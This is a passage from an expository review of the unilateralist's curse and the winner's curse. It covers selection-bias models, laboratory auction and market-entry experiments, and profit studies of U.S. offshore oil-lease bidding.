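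It helps if the people deciding can talk to each other. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) extends the jury model to include communication and mistrials, and finds general conditions under which jurors do best by voting honestly. Under those conditions, unanimous verdicts perform better than any other voting rule. Similarly, scientists who can talk to each other have less need to guess what their colleagues' silence means, provided they have no reason to mislead each other.

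The reply is right that the curse isn't inevitable in groups. But the original model is probably the better guide when aims differ or nobody knows how many others could act.

### Unilateral action that did good

Another objection is that, although individuals acting alone do more than a group would approve of, this has been good for the world. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* cites Harriet Tubman, Oskar Schindler and the physician Ignaz Semmelweis as examples. It argues that conformity, loyalty and the punishment of dissenters already make people too reluctant to act alone, and that another principle of caution would make them more reluctant.

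Bostrom and colleagues anticipated much of this. They concede that past progress often came from mavericks, and that Daniel Ellsberg would probably not have leaked the Pentagon Papers if he had followed their principle. But they suggest that people may remember mavericks' successes better than their failures. They also suggest that the curse may once have done good by offsetting too much deference to authority, and that this deference is weaker in science today.

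Several of the examples don't fit the model. Most of the people who failed to do what Schindler did were afraid or indifferent, or supported the persecution. They had not carefully concluded that rescuing Jews would harm the common good. A commenter on the post makes a similar point about the Pentagon Papers, that many of those who kept quiet had been involved in what the papers revealed.

In the earlier table, letting any of five parties act, instead of letting one chosen party decide, raises the chance of a harmful act by 42 percentage points and the chance of a beneficial act of equal size by 16. For the objection to hold, and free action to be better than one party deciding, beneficial opportunities must be at least 2.6 times as common as harmful ones, or correspondingly larger. For free action to be better than a majority vote, they would have to be about 18 times as common. That may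 well be true of opening restaurants or proposing scientific theories, where failures are small, successes spread, and nobody could hold a vote on every idea.

Armstrong's *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (2016) makes a similar distinction. He thinks "you are unlikely to succeed" can be a fair warning to an entrepreneur without being an argument against entrepreneurship. Society often expects individual error and has ways of catching it. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later stages of testing are designed to find such problems. But nobody was in a position to catch the harm from leaded petrol in the 1920s. Armstrong concludes that the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and he puts future AI in all three groups.

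### Learning only from what was tried

Experience may not correct this overoptimism. *Investment Strategy and Selection Bias* (Jehiel, 2018) shows how the record of past ventures can leave people overrating new ones indefinitely.

In his main example, half of businesses are lucrative and half are poor. A lucrative one is equally likely to give an investor a Good or a Medium impression, and a poor one is equally likely to give a Bad or a Medium impression. Different investors notice different things, so their impressions of the same business are independent. Suppose a lucrative business returns $100,000, a poor one returns nothing, and opening either costs $60,000. A business that looks Medium returns $50,000 on average, so nobody should open one.

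Investors in the model don't know these odds. An investor with a Medium idea checks how existing businesses that also seem Medium to her have done. If their owners all knew the odds, they opened only Good businesses, so every business she sees is lucrative. She concludes that Medium businesses are always lucrative and opens hers.

As more people do this, poor businesses join the record and the bias shrinks, but it doesn't disappear. Once everyone opens both Good and Medium businesses, two thirds of the existing businesses that look Medium to a newcomer are lucrative. She therefore expects $67,000 from opening a Medium-looking business, but on average she gets $50,000. The next newcomer sees the same proportions, so the bias persists.

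The investor overlooks that the owner of every business in her sample also formed an impression of it, and went ahead only because that impression was good enough. Her own idea hasn't been through this second test. If all investors had the same impression of each business, the owner's test would add nothing to hers and there would be no bias. Data on ideas that nobody pursued would also remove the bias.

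Jehiel finds that well-informed investors make the others more overoptimistic. The better the well-informed choose, the more impressive the record of past investments looks, and the more a newcomer overestimates what an idea like hers will earn. He proves these results for cases where a better impression of an idea always makes a higher return more likely. He also gives an example where that condition fails and investors open too few businesses.

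This makes dispositional optimism harder to identify. One sign of it was that a firm's estimates run high even on tracts it never bid for. Jehiel's investors could show the same sign, because they never underestimate an idea and can overrate even those they turn down. But their optimism comes from the record, so replacing them with more cautious people who learned from the same record in the same way would not remove the optimism.

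## Laboratory experiments on bidding and market entry

In a laboratory auction, the experimenter knows what the prize is worth, sees every bid, and can repeat the auction with more bidders or with people who have played before. The experimenter can therefore test whether bidders allow for the fact that the winner tends to have the highest estimate. Market entry games, which resemble the decision to found a company, test whether people who choose to compete overrate their own chances.

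### Jars of coins

Bazerman and Samuelson were the first to demonstrate the winner's curse in the laboratory, by auctioning jars of coins and similar objects. The average winner paid $10.01 for a prize worth $8. The bidders were 419 business students in 12 classes. The experimenters told them how many people were bidding, from 4 to 26, and revealed no results until each class had finished all four auctions.

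Most of the students bid cautiously. Based on the average relationship between estimates and bids, a student who valued a jar at about $17 would bid $10 for it. Kagel (2003), in *Common Value Auctions and the Winner's Curse*, concludes that the winners bid much more aggressively than the others, and notes that a few wildly high bids strongly affected the averages. The high average price therefore reflects some very bold bidding as well as high estimates.

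The students should have bid less in bigger groups, but group size had no detectable effect on their individual bids, and the winners in bigger groups paid more. The students had never played before and could not learn from one auction to the next, so practice might have corrected this mistake.

### Auctions with random estimates

In *The Winner's Curse and Public Information in Common Value Auctions*, Kagel and Levin (1986) gave bidders a chance to learn. The experimenters picked the prize's value at random and gave each bidder a private estimate, equally likely to fall anywhere within a known distance of the true value. Suppose the prize is worth $100 and the distance is $12, so estimates range from $88 to $112. The highest of four estimates averages $107.20, and the highest of seven averages $109. Someone who always bids $12 below her estimate never loses money. If everyone does this,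 the winner makes an average of $4.80 in a group of four and $3 in a group of seven.

Chance alone decides who gets a high estimate in these auctions, so no bidder habitually overestimates. If winners lose money on average, it can't be because they tend to be optimistic about the prize's value.

Bidders started with a cash balance, usually about $10, and had to drop out if they lost it. After each auction they saw all the bids, the estimates behind them and the true value. Beginners still did badly. Kagel reports the first nine auctions, after two or three practice rounds, from each of 11 experiments. Only 17 percent of these auctions made the winner a profit, and 41 percent of the participants eventually went bankrupt. Of all bids, 59 percent were higher than the prize's average value to someone holding the highest estimate, so a few wild bids could not have caused these losses.

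The 1986 experiment used people who had already taken part in at least one series of auctions. This table compares their average profit per auction, and the beginners', with what they would have made if everyone had bid rationally and cared only about average winnings:

| Bidders | Actual profit | Rational profit |
|---|---|---|
| Beginners | −$2.57 | $1.90 |
| Some experience, 3–4 bidders | $4.32 | $7.48 |
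| Some experience, 6–7 bidders | −$0.54 | $4.82 |

With two or three rivals, the experienced bidders made more than half the profit that rational bidding would have earned. When the same people moved to larger groups, they lost money. Rational bidders would also earn less in larger groups, but these bidders' profits fell further because they raised their bids when they should have lowered them. Kagel infers that they had learned what worked in small groups without learning why it worked.

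When beginners bid in these auctions, the bidder with the highest estimate won only 60 percent of the time. Winners were therefore often people who bid high relative to their own estimates, so selection on error is only part of the reason they overpaid.

One objection is that the rules encouraged recklessness, since a bidder with $2 left can lose only $2, however much she overbids. But this doesn't readily explain why the same people made money in small groups and lost it in large ones. *The Winner's Curse: Experiments with Buyers and with Sellers* (Lind and Plott, 1991) repeated and extended these experiments, and Kagel lists it among the studies that found the curse.

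People may also bid high because they like gambling. Holt and Sherman (2000), in *Risk Aversion and the Winner's Curse*, used an auction in which attitudes to risk should not affect rational bids. The prize is the sum of two amounts, and each of the two bidders sees one of them. Suppose each amount is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $10, and Dana sees that hers is $4. The other amount averages $5, so the prize seems to be worth $9. But if her rival follows the same bidding rule, Dana wins only when the other amount is below $4. It then averages $2, so the prize is worth $6 on average. If both bidders are rational, each bids the amount she sees. Holt and Sherman's subjects still clearly suffered from the winner's curse.

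### Whether experience cures it

Bidders improve with practice, but slowly. Kagel, Levin and colleagues (1989), in *First-Price Common Value Auctions*, found that average profits became positive as bidders gained experience and the worst of them went bankrupt. Profits were still far below what rational bidding would have earned, and a sizable minority of bids were too high. Some of the improvement may have come from bad bidders dropping out rather than from learning.

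Very long practice does seem to reduce the curse. Kagel and Levin (1999), in *Common Value Auctions with Insider Information*, report that "super-experienced" bidders had largely overcome it. They also added an insider who knew more about the prize than the other bidders. Outsiders in such an auction have an extra reason to be careful, because they tend to win when the insider knows that the prize is poor. The insider's presence made little difference to how severe the curse was among inexperienced bidders.

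Douglas Dyer, Kagel and Levin tested whether professionals bid better than students, using managers from construction firms. The lowest bid won, as in a construction tender. According to Thaler, who described the study before its publication in 1989, the managers did no better or worse than the students, who lost money in both small and large groups.

A construction firm that made this mistake in its real tenders would soon go bankrupt. The experimenters believed that the managers had learned rules of thumb that protected them in their own trade but didn't help in an unfamiliar auction. That is plausible, but the auctions could not show how the managers bid at work. Thaler mentions another suggestion, that the managers were better at colluding than at bidding competitively.

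People can make the same mistake even without rivals. In a problem by Samuelson and Bazerman, a buyer offers to take over a company whose shares are equally likely to be worth anything from $0 to $100 to the owners. The owners know the value and will accept any offer that at least matches it. The shares are worth 50 percent more to the buyer. Most people reason that the shares are worth $50 on average to the owners and $75 to the buyer, so they offer something in between.

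But the owners will accept $60 only if the shares are worth $60 or less to them. On average, the shares are then worth $30 to the owners and $45 to the buyer, who loses $15. The buyer loses an average of a quarter of any accepted offer, so the best offer is $0.

Weiner, Bazerman and Carroll gave this problem to 69 business students 20 times each, with real money and full results after every attempt. A student who offered $60 every time would typically make 12 purchases and lose money on eight of them. Five students learned to offer a dollar or less. The rest showed no sign of learning, and the average bid rose slightly toward the end.

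### Betting on one's own rank

People in an auction bid on something outside themselves, but a founder also bets on being better than other founders. In *Overconfidence and Excess Entry* (1999), the economists Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo designed a game to isolate that bet. Danková and Servátka, who later repeated the game, describe it in detail in *Gender Robustness of Overconfidence and Excess Entry* (2019).

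There were eight sessions, each with 12 to 16 people and 24 rounds. In every round each player had $10, and the experimenters announced the market's capacity, c, which was 2, 4, 6 or 8. All players then decided at the same time whether to enter. Those who stayed out kept their $10. The c highest-ranked entrants shared another $50, and the other entrants lost their $10. With a capacity of four, for example, the top four entrants gained $20, $15, $10 and $5.

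In half of the rounds, chance determined the ranks. In the other half, ranks depended on how well players did on puzzles or on a quiz about sports and current events. Nobody learned their rank until all 24 rounds were over. Every player faced both kinds of round, so the chance rounds show how willing each person was to take risks when skill didn't affect their rank.

If the number of entrants, E, is at least c, their total profit is

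50 − 10(E − c) dollars.

The entrants' combined profit falls to zero when there are five more entrants than places. Camerer and Lovallo found that it averaged $16.87 when ranks were set by chance and −$1.56 when they were set by skill. Each surplus entrant lowers that profit by $10, so the prospect of competing on skill brought in nearly two more people per round.

The losses all came from the four of the eight sessions in which the experimenters mentioned skill when inviting people. They told people that their payoff would depend on their knowledge of sports and current events, and added: "If you are very good you might earn a considerable sum of money." Among these volunteers, total profit fell from $13.96 with chance ranks to −$13.13 with skill ranks. In the other four sessions, where the invitation did not mention skill, total profit fell from $19.79 to $10.83, so more people entered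 but the entrants as a group still made money.

Camerer and Lovallo attribute the difference to reference group neglect, since the volunteers were competing against other people who had answered the same invitation.

### Overconfidence or a wrong headcount

People might also enter too often because they don't expect many others to enter. To check this, Camerer and Lovallo paid players for correctly forecasting the number of entrants in each round. A forecast of F entrants implies that the average entrant will earn

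(50 − 10(F − c)) / F dollars.

Suppose the capacity is four and Omar enters. If he forecasts six entrants, he expects the average entrant to make $5. Entering is then reasonable even for an average player, and if 11 people enter, his mistake was underestimating the number of entrants. If he correctly forecasts 11, he expects the average entrant to lose $1.82, so he must believe that he will do better than most of the others.

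If players entered more often in the skill rounds because they underestimated how many others would enter, they would have expected the average entrant to earn more in those rounds than in the chance rounds. If they were overconfident about their own skill, they would have expected the average entrant to earn less and entered anyway. The players' forecasts mainly supported overconfidence. According to Cain and colleagues, players expected to make money while other entrants lost it.

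This is better evidence about overconfidence than about reference group neglect, because the invitation may have attracted men who would have overrated themselves whoever they competed against. Camerer and Lovallo did not report the quiz scores, so it is unclear whether the volunteers were stronger competitors than the other players. The comparison is also uneven, because two of the four sessions with the ordinary invitation included women and used puzzles, while all four volunteer sessions consisted of men taking the quiz.

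### Easy contests and hard ones

Overplacement tends to be greatest on easy tasks, so if it drives entry, easy markets should attract too many entrants and hard ones too few. Cain and colleagues report that Moore and Cain (2007) and Moore, Oesch and Zietsma (2007) both found this pattern.

Their own first experiment shows how strong the preference can be. They gave 160 people an easy quiz and a hard quiz of maths and logic puzzles, then had them choose which one to compete on. In each group of 40, one contest had a $90 prize and the other a $45 prize, and entrants who ranked higher had a better chance of winning. If people had spread themselves sensibly, about two thirds would have chosen the contest with the larger prize.

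About two thirds of participants chose the easy quiz. Seventy percent chose it when it carried the larger prize, and 64 percent still did when it carried the smaller one. A place in the easy quiz was worth $2.52 on average, compared with $5.09 for the hard one. Of the 107 people who took the easy quiz, 74 would have had better prospects in the hard one.

Participants chose the easy contest because they thought they had beaten the others, even though they expected most people to choose it too. They underestimated their own scores on the easy quiz, getting about seven of the ten questions right but thinking they had got about six.

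In a second experiment, people could also stay out and take a 10 percent chance of $15. Only 15 percent did so, while 64 percent chose the easy contest and 21 percent the hard one. The average scores, and what people believed about them, differed between the two sets of entrants:

| | Believed lead over the average participant | Actual lead |
|---|---|---|
| Entrants to the easy contest, on the easy quiz | 0.58 questions | 0.08 questions |
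| Entrants to the hard contest, on the hard quiz | 0.24 questions | 0.44 questions |

Entrants to the easy contest thought they had an advantage but had almost none. Entrants to the hard contest were better than average and, if anything, underestimated their advantage. They believed they had answered 5.3 questions correctly when they had answered 2.3, but they thought other people had done well too. Confident volunteers for a difficult task may therefore be right that they are better than most people.

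Entrants were better than the average participant, but that didn't help them much because they were competing against one another. Someone who correctly believes she is better than the general public may be only average among entrants.

To test whether people forget their competitors, Cain and colleagues had half of the participants estimate everyone's scores and choices before choosing a contest. Of those who made the estimates first, 65 percent chose the easy contest, compared with 64 percent of those who didn't. The researchers concluded that underestimating competitors matters more than ignoring them, which counts against the simplest version of reference group neglect. Telling founders to "consider the competition" is unlikely to help them unless they also get better information about it.

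Another experiment may support the opposite conclusion. Bolger, Pulford and Colman (2008), in *Market Entry Decisions*, had 96 people play 24 rounds of an entry game to test whether overconfidence causes excess entry when payoffs depend partly on skill. Cain and colleagues cite it as suggesting that entrepreneurs overestimate their absolute performance. But people overestimate themselves most on hard tasks, so if that error drove entry, the hard contests should have been more crowded than the easy ones.

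The researchers also looked for the same pattern in American business records. Across 118 industries, the ratio of new firms to existing ones was higher in industries that people rated as easier to succeed in. But people may think an industry is easy because they see many firms starting in it, and a high rate of entry doesn't show that too many firms entered.

### Repeating the experiment with women and men

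All the players in sessions 3 to 8 of Camerer and Lovallo's experiment were men. Danková and Servátka repeated it with equal numbers of women and men. They tested 118 students in New Zealand with mazes and a quiz on sports and current events, and 112 in the Czech Republic with addition problems, which men and women solve about equally well. The table shows the entrants' average total profit. The Czech amounts are in crowns divided by ten, because the payoffs there were nominally ten times as large.

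| Sessions and ranking | Original | New Zealand | Czech Republic |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sessions, chance | 16.87 | 29.27 | 23.54 |
| All sessions, skill | −1.56 | 26.15 | 20.73 |
| Volunteers for a skill contest, chance | 13.96 | 33.33 | 21.04 |
| Volunteers for a skill contest, skill | −13.13 | 28.54 | 20.42 |

Profits were again lower when ranks depended on skill, but by only about $3, compared with $18 in the original. Neither difference was statistically significant. In New Zealand, leaving out the two sessions that used mazes made the evidence slightly stronger (p = 0.08). The effect of skill was not significantly larger among volunteers in either country.

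These experiments are informative even though they found no clear effect. If each pair of rounds compared is treated as independent evidence, the New Zealand results are consistent with a difference of up to about $8 and the Czech results with one of up to about $7, both well below the original $18. However, rounds played by the same people are not independent, and each experiment had only eight sessions. The true uncertainty is therefore larger than these figures suggest, as it is for the original result.

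Danková and Servátka conclude that the original finding does not hold in a population of both sexes. In New Zealand, the women who volunteered entered in 27 percent of their decisions, compared with 43 percent for women in the ordinary sessions. Danková and Servátka consider this rational because the women volunteers scored lower on the quiz than the men. But their analysis provides no evidence that the women held back only when the quiz mattered.

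Including women can't fully explain the different results. If it did, the men in New Zealand and the Czech Republic should still have entered more often in the skill rounds, but the analysis found no significant difference between men and women in how they responded to skill ranks. The researchers mention other possible reasons, including the different countries, the twenty years between the studies, and the original study's two sessions with business students. Small differences in recruitment may also have mattered.

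Reference group neglect predicts excess entry when volunteers face unusually strong opponents. The volunteers in the replications did not, because they were no better at the tasks than other participants. The absence of reference group neglect in these experiments is therefore only weak evidence that people would notice stronger opponents if they faced them.

More recent evidence does link overconfidence to entry. In *Overconfidence, misjudgment, and entry in experimental entrepreneurial markets*, Rotondi (2024) ran an experiment with a winner-take-all market in Panama's business community rather than at a university. Overconfidence made participants more likely to enter, but mainly those who already belonged to entrepreneurial networks. Confidence may therefore matter less than having the contacts to act on it.

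Together, the entry games support the idea that people compete where they think they are better than others. They give much weaker support to the idea that volunteers in general are unusually overconfident. Whether volunteers overrate themselves depends on the task, and two later experiments did not reproduce the largest effect, which came from four all-male sessions.

### Small stakes and missing feedback

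The sums in these games were small. In Danková and Servátka's experiment, only one of the 24 rounds counted for payment, and entrants could lose only money that the experimenters had just given them. Samuelson and Bazerman ran their company takeover problem both with and without real money. Paying people lowered the offers somewhat, but more than 90 percent made an offer in both cases. Modest incentives evidently don't remove the error, but these results don't show what people would do with their savings at risk, or who would still volunteer.

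Players in the original entry game also didn't learn their ranks until the end, so those who overrated themselves had no way to find out while playing. Moore and Cain gave people full results over 12 rounds, but easy contests still attracted too many entrants. Few founders start a dozen companies, as Cain and colleagues point out, and starting one may teach them more about their own abilities than about their competitors'. But a real failure costs more and is more memorable than losing $10, and real founders can often see who is already in the market before they enter.

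The entry games also leave out a founder's mistakes about how many customers exist or whether the product will work, which could matter more than any of the above. The experimenters announced how many people could succeed and how much money they would share, so players could be wrong only about themselves and each other.

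## Bids and returns in offshore oil-lease auctions

The companies that bid for offshore oil in the United States risk millions of dollars, employ specialists to estimate what they are buying, and bid in sale after sale. If they still overpay, small stakes and inexperience can't be the reason. The government also keeps unusually good records of every bid and of the oil and gas each tract later produced, so researchers can compare what companies paid with what they got.

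### How a lease sale works

The federal government began selling offshore oil leases in 1954. A tract usually covers eight or nine square miles of seabed. Before a sale, companies may run seismic surveys, which use sound waves to map the rock, but may not drill. Hendricks, Porter and Tan (2003), in *Bidding Rings and the Winner's Curse*, explain that several companies usually share the roughly $12 million cost of surveying about 50 tracts. They get the same data but interpret it differently, so they often favour different tracts. Each company typically rejects at least half of the tracts, studies the others more closely, and bids on about 80 percent of those.

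Each company submitted a sealed bid for every tract it wanted. The government could reject the highest bid if it seemed too low. Otherwise, the highest bidder paid its full bid at once and, if it found oil or gas, also paid the government a royalty, which was one sixth of revenue in the early decades. It lost the lease if it did not start exploring within five years.

Officials announce every bid and bidder, so the winner learns immediately how far it outbid everyone else, although it may not know for years what the tract is worth. Haile, Hendricks and Porter (2010), in *Recent U.S. Offshore Oil and Gas Lease Bidding*, report that on tracts sold before 1980 with at least two bidders, the second-highest bid was on average 44 percent below the highest. With ten or more bidders, the gap was still 30 percent.

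### A company that bought too much

In the early 1960s, Atlantic Refining bought almost everything it bid on at one sale in the Gulf of Mexico, and its budget suffered for the next couple of years. Edward Capen, one of the three engineers behind the 1971 claim, told the story to AAPG Explorer, a magazine for petroleum geologists. Management asked the research department to prevent a repeat. William Campbell started from a doctoral thesis on bidding. The thesis contained an error but suggested that a company should bid less than its estimate.

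At the next sale, Atlantic overcorrected and bought nothing. Campbell cut the bids by about 30 percent, while the geologists separately lowered their estimates of the chances of success and the geophysicists lowered their estimates of the targets' size. Each had a good reason to cut, but together they corrected for the same mistake three times.

Campbell and Robert Clapp then built a computer simulation that ran the bidding 20,000 times. The engineers assumed a lognormal distribution, under which an estimate is as likely to be double the true value as half of it. They advised bidding about 30 percent of the estimated value, depending on the competition and the uncertainty.

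Bidding well below one's own estimate can be reasonable when estimates are poor. If estimates are typically wrong by a factor of two, the highest of five will typically be 2.2 times the true value, and the highest of ten 2.9 times. A winner that bid half of its estimate would overpay in both cases. One that bid 30 percent would pay 67 percent of the true value against four rivals and 87 percent against nine.

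The engineers argued that a company "tends to win tracts (or prizes) which it has overvalued". *On Competitive Bidding*, which quotes them, found with a mathematical model that the argument holds much more generally.

Capen remembers the industry's returns on offshore leases as "miserable". But Atlantic also had a commercial reason to spread this message, because if its rivals bid less too, every company would pay less and the government would lose the difference. According to Capen, the head of research saw publication as "legalized collusion". Someone outside the industry therefore needed to check the claim that the whole industry was overpaying.

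Atlantic, later Atlantic Richfield (Arco), used the strategy from 1967 until it merged with BP more than 30 years later. Capen recalls one sale where the strategy saved about $300 million. He also says many managers disliked it because lower bids win fewer leases. The results could take five to ten years to appear, and by then the people who had overbid had moved to other jobs.

### What the tracts turned out to be worth

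Hendricks, Porter and Boudreau (1987), in *Information, Returns, and Bidding Behavior in OCS Auctions*, matched bids to later production for 1,200 tracts off Louisiana and Texas that were sold between 1954 and 1969. Of these, 1,056 were "wildcat" tracts in areas with no known deposit, and 144 were "drainage" tracts next to a known deposit.

They calculated each tract's value as its revenue minus drilling costs, then subtracted the royalty and the winning bid to find the company's profit. They used oil and gas prices from the time of the sale and discounted future revenue at 5 percent a year after inflation. Prices later rose sharply, but bidders in the 1960s had little reason to expect that. These are the averages per tract, in millions of 1972 dollars:

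| | Wildcat tracts | Drainage tracts |
|---|---|---|
| Value after drilling costs | 5.27 | 13.51 |
| Winning bid | 2.67 | 5.76 |
| Company's profit | 1.22 | 4.63 |
| Government's share of the value | 77% | 66% |
| Number of bidders | 3.5 | 2.7 |

On average, then, the winners made money. They lost money on most wildcat tracts, because only 385 of the 1,056 produced anything, but profits from the successes more than covered those losses. Buying the tracts was therefore a sensible gamble, and the loss on a typical purchase isn't evidence of overpayment.

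These profits are before subtracting the cost of surveys and preparing bids. In *Empirical Implications of Equilibrium Bidding in First-Price, Symmetric, Common Value Auctions*, Hendricks, Pinkse and Porter (2003) studied 1,260 wildcat tracts from sales up to 1970, using production records up to 1991, and found an average profit of $4.3 million per tract in 1982 dollars. But they estimate that each company spent several hundred thousand dollars investigating each tract, including those it lost. These costs may have used up the whole profit.

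Even then, the companies would have earned about 5 percent a year after inflation, because the calculation had already allowed for that return. An oil executive might well call that miserable for such a risky business. Capen's complaint and the production records therefore conflict less than they first seem to, but the records don't support the harsher claim that winners as a group lost money.

### Which companies overpaid

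The 1987 study also calculated what each company would have earned if it had won every tract it bid on, at the price it bid. This calculation is close to the earlier test for dispositional optimism because it includes the tracts the company lost.

The researchers then multiplied all of a company's bids by the same number, kept its rivals' bids unchanged, and looked for the number that gave the largest profit. A result of 0.5 means that the company would have done best by halving its bids. The table shows some of the bidders, with profits in millions of 1972 dollars:

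| Bidder | Tracts won | Profit per tract won | Profit per tract if it had won every bid | Best multiple of its bids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shell | 164 | 3.25 | 5.09 | 0.85 |
| Continental, Cities, Arco and Getty, bidding as a group | 132 | 2.18 | 3.62 | 0.45 |
| Standard Oil of California | 125 | 1.57 | 5.76 | 0.30 |
| Gulf | 64 | 4.52 | 4.64 | 0.75 |
| Forest | 57 | −0.17 | 3.81 | 1.10 |
| Texaco | 44 | −8.50 | −1.18 | 0.15 |
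| All bidders | 1,200 | 1.63 | 3.76 | |

Across all bidders, the tracts that companies won were less profitable than the tracts they bid on, by more than $2 million each. Selection on error predicts this gap, but most companies had bid low enough to make a profit anyway.

Texaco, by contrast, would have lost money even if it had won every tract it bid on. If its estimates for those tracts had been right on average, it would have broken even by bidding its full estimate for each one, so it must have either overestimated the tracts or bid more than it thought they were worth. Hendricks, Porter and Boudreau conclude that it consistently overestimated them. This could be partly because companies are more likely to bid on tracts they estimate highly, but Texaco's rivals chose tracts in the same way, and their bids would have been profitable.

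Texaco's losses are the best evidence of dispositional optimism in these auctions, but companies like it were not typical winners. Texaco won fewer than 4 percent of the tracts. Forest's small loss looks more like bad luck, because its bids would have been profitable on average if they had all won.

Most companies would have earned more by bidding less. Standard Oil of California would have made $358 million instead of $196 million by bidding 30 percent of what it did. Even the group that included Arco should have bid less than half as much, although six of the eight wildcat sales took place before Arco adopted its new strategy. These figures exaggerate what a company could have gained in practice, because the researchers chose the most profitable multiple of its actual bids after seeing the results, and one or two tracts sometimes changed which multiple was best. Still, the high bids suggest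 that some companies underestimated the winner's curse.

### Did the bids allow for the winner's curse?

Profits on wildcat tracts fell as the number of bidders rose, and were negative when seven or more companies bid. This resembles the laboratory auctions, where people who did well in small groups lost money in larger ones.

But another explanation is that companies bid without knowing how many rivals they will face. A company that expects four rivals will correct too little when there are eight and too much when there is one. It can therefore correct by the right amount on average and still lose money on the crowded tracts.

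To test this, Hendricks, Pinkse and Porter needed a measure of competition that companies could roughly observe before bidding. Oil companies employ scouts who see which rivals are surveying an area, but the scouts can't tell which tracts those rivals have rejected. The researchers therefore counted the large companies that bid on a tract or on nearby tracts. They compared 752 tracts with more than six such companies to 501 tracts with one to six. Average profits were about the same in both groups, which suggests that companies allowed for the number of likely rivals.

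The researchers also measured the winner's curse directly. For each bid amount, they compared the average value of all tracts that received such a bid with that of the tracts won at that amount. The tracts won were worth less, by an average of $2.7 million where competition was low and $6.1 million where it was high. A company that ignored this difference would have greatly overestimated the value of the tracts it won. But at every bid level, the large companies bid less on average than even this lower value. Where competition was high, they bid about a third of it.

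A stricter test asks whether they reduced their bids by the right amount. Suppose a company bids b. Let G be the chance that every rival bids less, and g the rate at which that chance rises as the company increases its bid. Raising the bid by a dollar costs a dollar in the cases where the company would have won anyway. It also wins a few more tracts, each worth v − b in profit, where v is the value of a tract on which the company and its strongest rival are tied. The best bid balances the two:

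g(v − b) = G, so v = b + G/g.

Suppose a company bids $4 million and has a 40 percent chance of winning, and bidding another $100,000 would raise that chance by one percentage point. Its bid makes sense if the tract is worth $8 million when its bid nearly ties with the highest rival bid. The researchers could compare this figure with what such tracts turned out to be worth.

Where competition was high, the two matched for most bids, but not for very small or very large ones. Where it was low, companies that bid more than about $1 million behaved as if tracts were worth more than they were. For both groups of tracts, the researchers rejected the hypothesis that companies ignored the bad news in winning. Texaco was again an exception, because its bids exceeded the average value of the tracts even before accounting for that bad news. The two studies cover many of the same sales, so this does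 not independently confirm the 1987 result.

Companies overbid where there was less competition, which is surprising because laboratory results suggest the opposite. The test may be part of the reason. If bidders knew of differences between tracts that don't appear in the records, the figures could fail to match even when every company had bid correctly. Compiani, Haile and Sant'Anna (2020) address hidden differences, along with companies' decisions about which auctions to enter, in *Common Values, Unobserved Heterogeneity, and Endogenous Entry in US Offshore Oil Lease Auctions*.

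Economists also disagree about whether these are common-value auctions. If companies differ mainly in their costs, the highest bidder may be the one that can extract the oil most cheaply, and winning would not suggest that it had overestimated the tract's value. Hendricks, Pinkse and Porter find that the bids and later production fit a common-value model better.

Before 1975, any group of oil companies could legally pool their information and bid together, which should have reduced the winner's curse. Yet the twelve largest bidders joined with one another in only 18.6 percent of their bids. Hendricks, Porter and Tan explain this with a model in which fear of the curse makes companies bid cautiously or stay out. A company with a very high estimate can then expect to win at a low price, so it may not want partners who would take a share. The companies most likely to have overestimated a tract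 therefore had the least reason to compare estimates with their rivals. As the model predicts, large companies rarely bid together on tracts with fewer than five likely bidders.

### Bidding against a neighbour who has already drilled

The company that owns the tract next to a drainage tract has an advantage in bidding for it, because the company learns much more from its own wells than anyone can from a seismic survey. Outsiders therefore need the same extra caution as bidders who face an insider in laboratory auctions.

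Hendricks and Porter (1988), in *An Empirical Study of an Auction with Asymmetric Information*, examined 114 of these tracts, sold between 1959 and 1969. Neighbours won 62 percent of the tracts they bid on and kept about 44 percent of the value, roughly twice the companies' share on wildcat tracts. Outsiders made almost no profit on average, losing money on tracts where no neighbour had bid and making money where they had outbid one.

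Outsiders have a reason to bid despite the neighbour's advantage. If they always stayed away, the neighbour could offer the minimum price for a valuable tract, and an outsider could profit by bidding slightly more. In the auction's equilibrium, outsiders bid just enough to keep the neighbour from bidding too low, and their average profit is zero. Their actual average profit was close to zero, and they would have lost money had they ignored the neighbour's advantage.

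The neighbours' high profits may also reflect weak competition. Of the 74 tracts with more than one neighbouring company, fewer than 20 received bids from more than one neighbour. Hendricks and Porter think neighbours probably coordinated their bids, which was legal at the time.

Porter argues in his survey *The Role of Information in U.S. Offshore Oil and Gas Lease Auctions* (1995) that equilibrium models accurately predict the results of these sales. That fits the average results reasonably well, but not Texaco's.

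### The boom of 1980 and the collapse in bidding

The early sales took place while oil prices were stable. Haile and colleagues follow the record into a less settled period. The table gives averages per tract in millions of 1982 dollars, again using prices from the time of each sale:

| Period of sale | Winning bid | Company's profit | Government's share of the value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1954–1972 | 9.54 | 1.60 | 89% |
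| 1980–1982 | 16.93 | −12.32 | more than all of it |
| 1983–1987 | 2.73 | 6.25 | 46% |
| 1988–1992 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 70% |

Companies lost about $7 billion on the 578 tracts they bought between 1980 and 1982, even though the industry had been bidding for a quarter of a century and the 1971 paper had been available for nine years. Bids were so high probably in large part because oil prices had just risen sharply and many people expected them to keep rising. Prices fell instead, so the companies' actual losses were even larger than the table shows.

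This looks like a shared error in the oil-price forecast, which bidders would not have corrected by allowing for the winner's curse. I can't tell as easily whether the forecast was unreasonable, or reasonable but turned out wrong. The same fall in prices affected all 578 tracts, so they aren't independent tests of the forecast.

In 1983, the government began offering most of the offshore area at once, instead of only selected tracts, many of which companies had nominated. It offered 7,175 tracts between 1954 and 1982 and 241,980 between 1983 and 2006. Between the two periods, the average number of bids on a tract that received any fell from 3.2 to 1.3, and the average highest bid fell from $15 million to about $1 million.

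With thirty times as many tracts on offer, companies had less need to compete for the same ones, so lower bids do not prove that they had learned to bid more cautiously. The tracts were also different. Under the old system, every bidder knew from a nomination that at least one other company thought the tract was promising, while the new sales included tracts that earlier owners had given up without exploring. Haile and colleagues also consider collusion and better surveys, but do not settle on one explanation.

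The average gap between the two highest bids was 48 percent in 1998–2002, slightly more than before 1980, even though better surveys should have brought companies' estimates closer together. The cost of analysing a detailed three-dimensional survey of 50 square miles fell from $8 million in 1980 to less than $100,000 in 2000, and the method became common in the 1990s. Companies apparently still disagreed widely about what a tract was worth, although the mix of tracts had changed too much to be sure.

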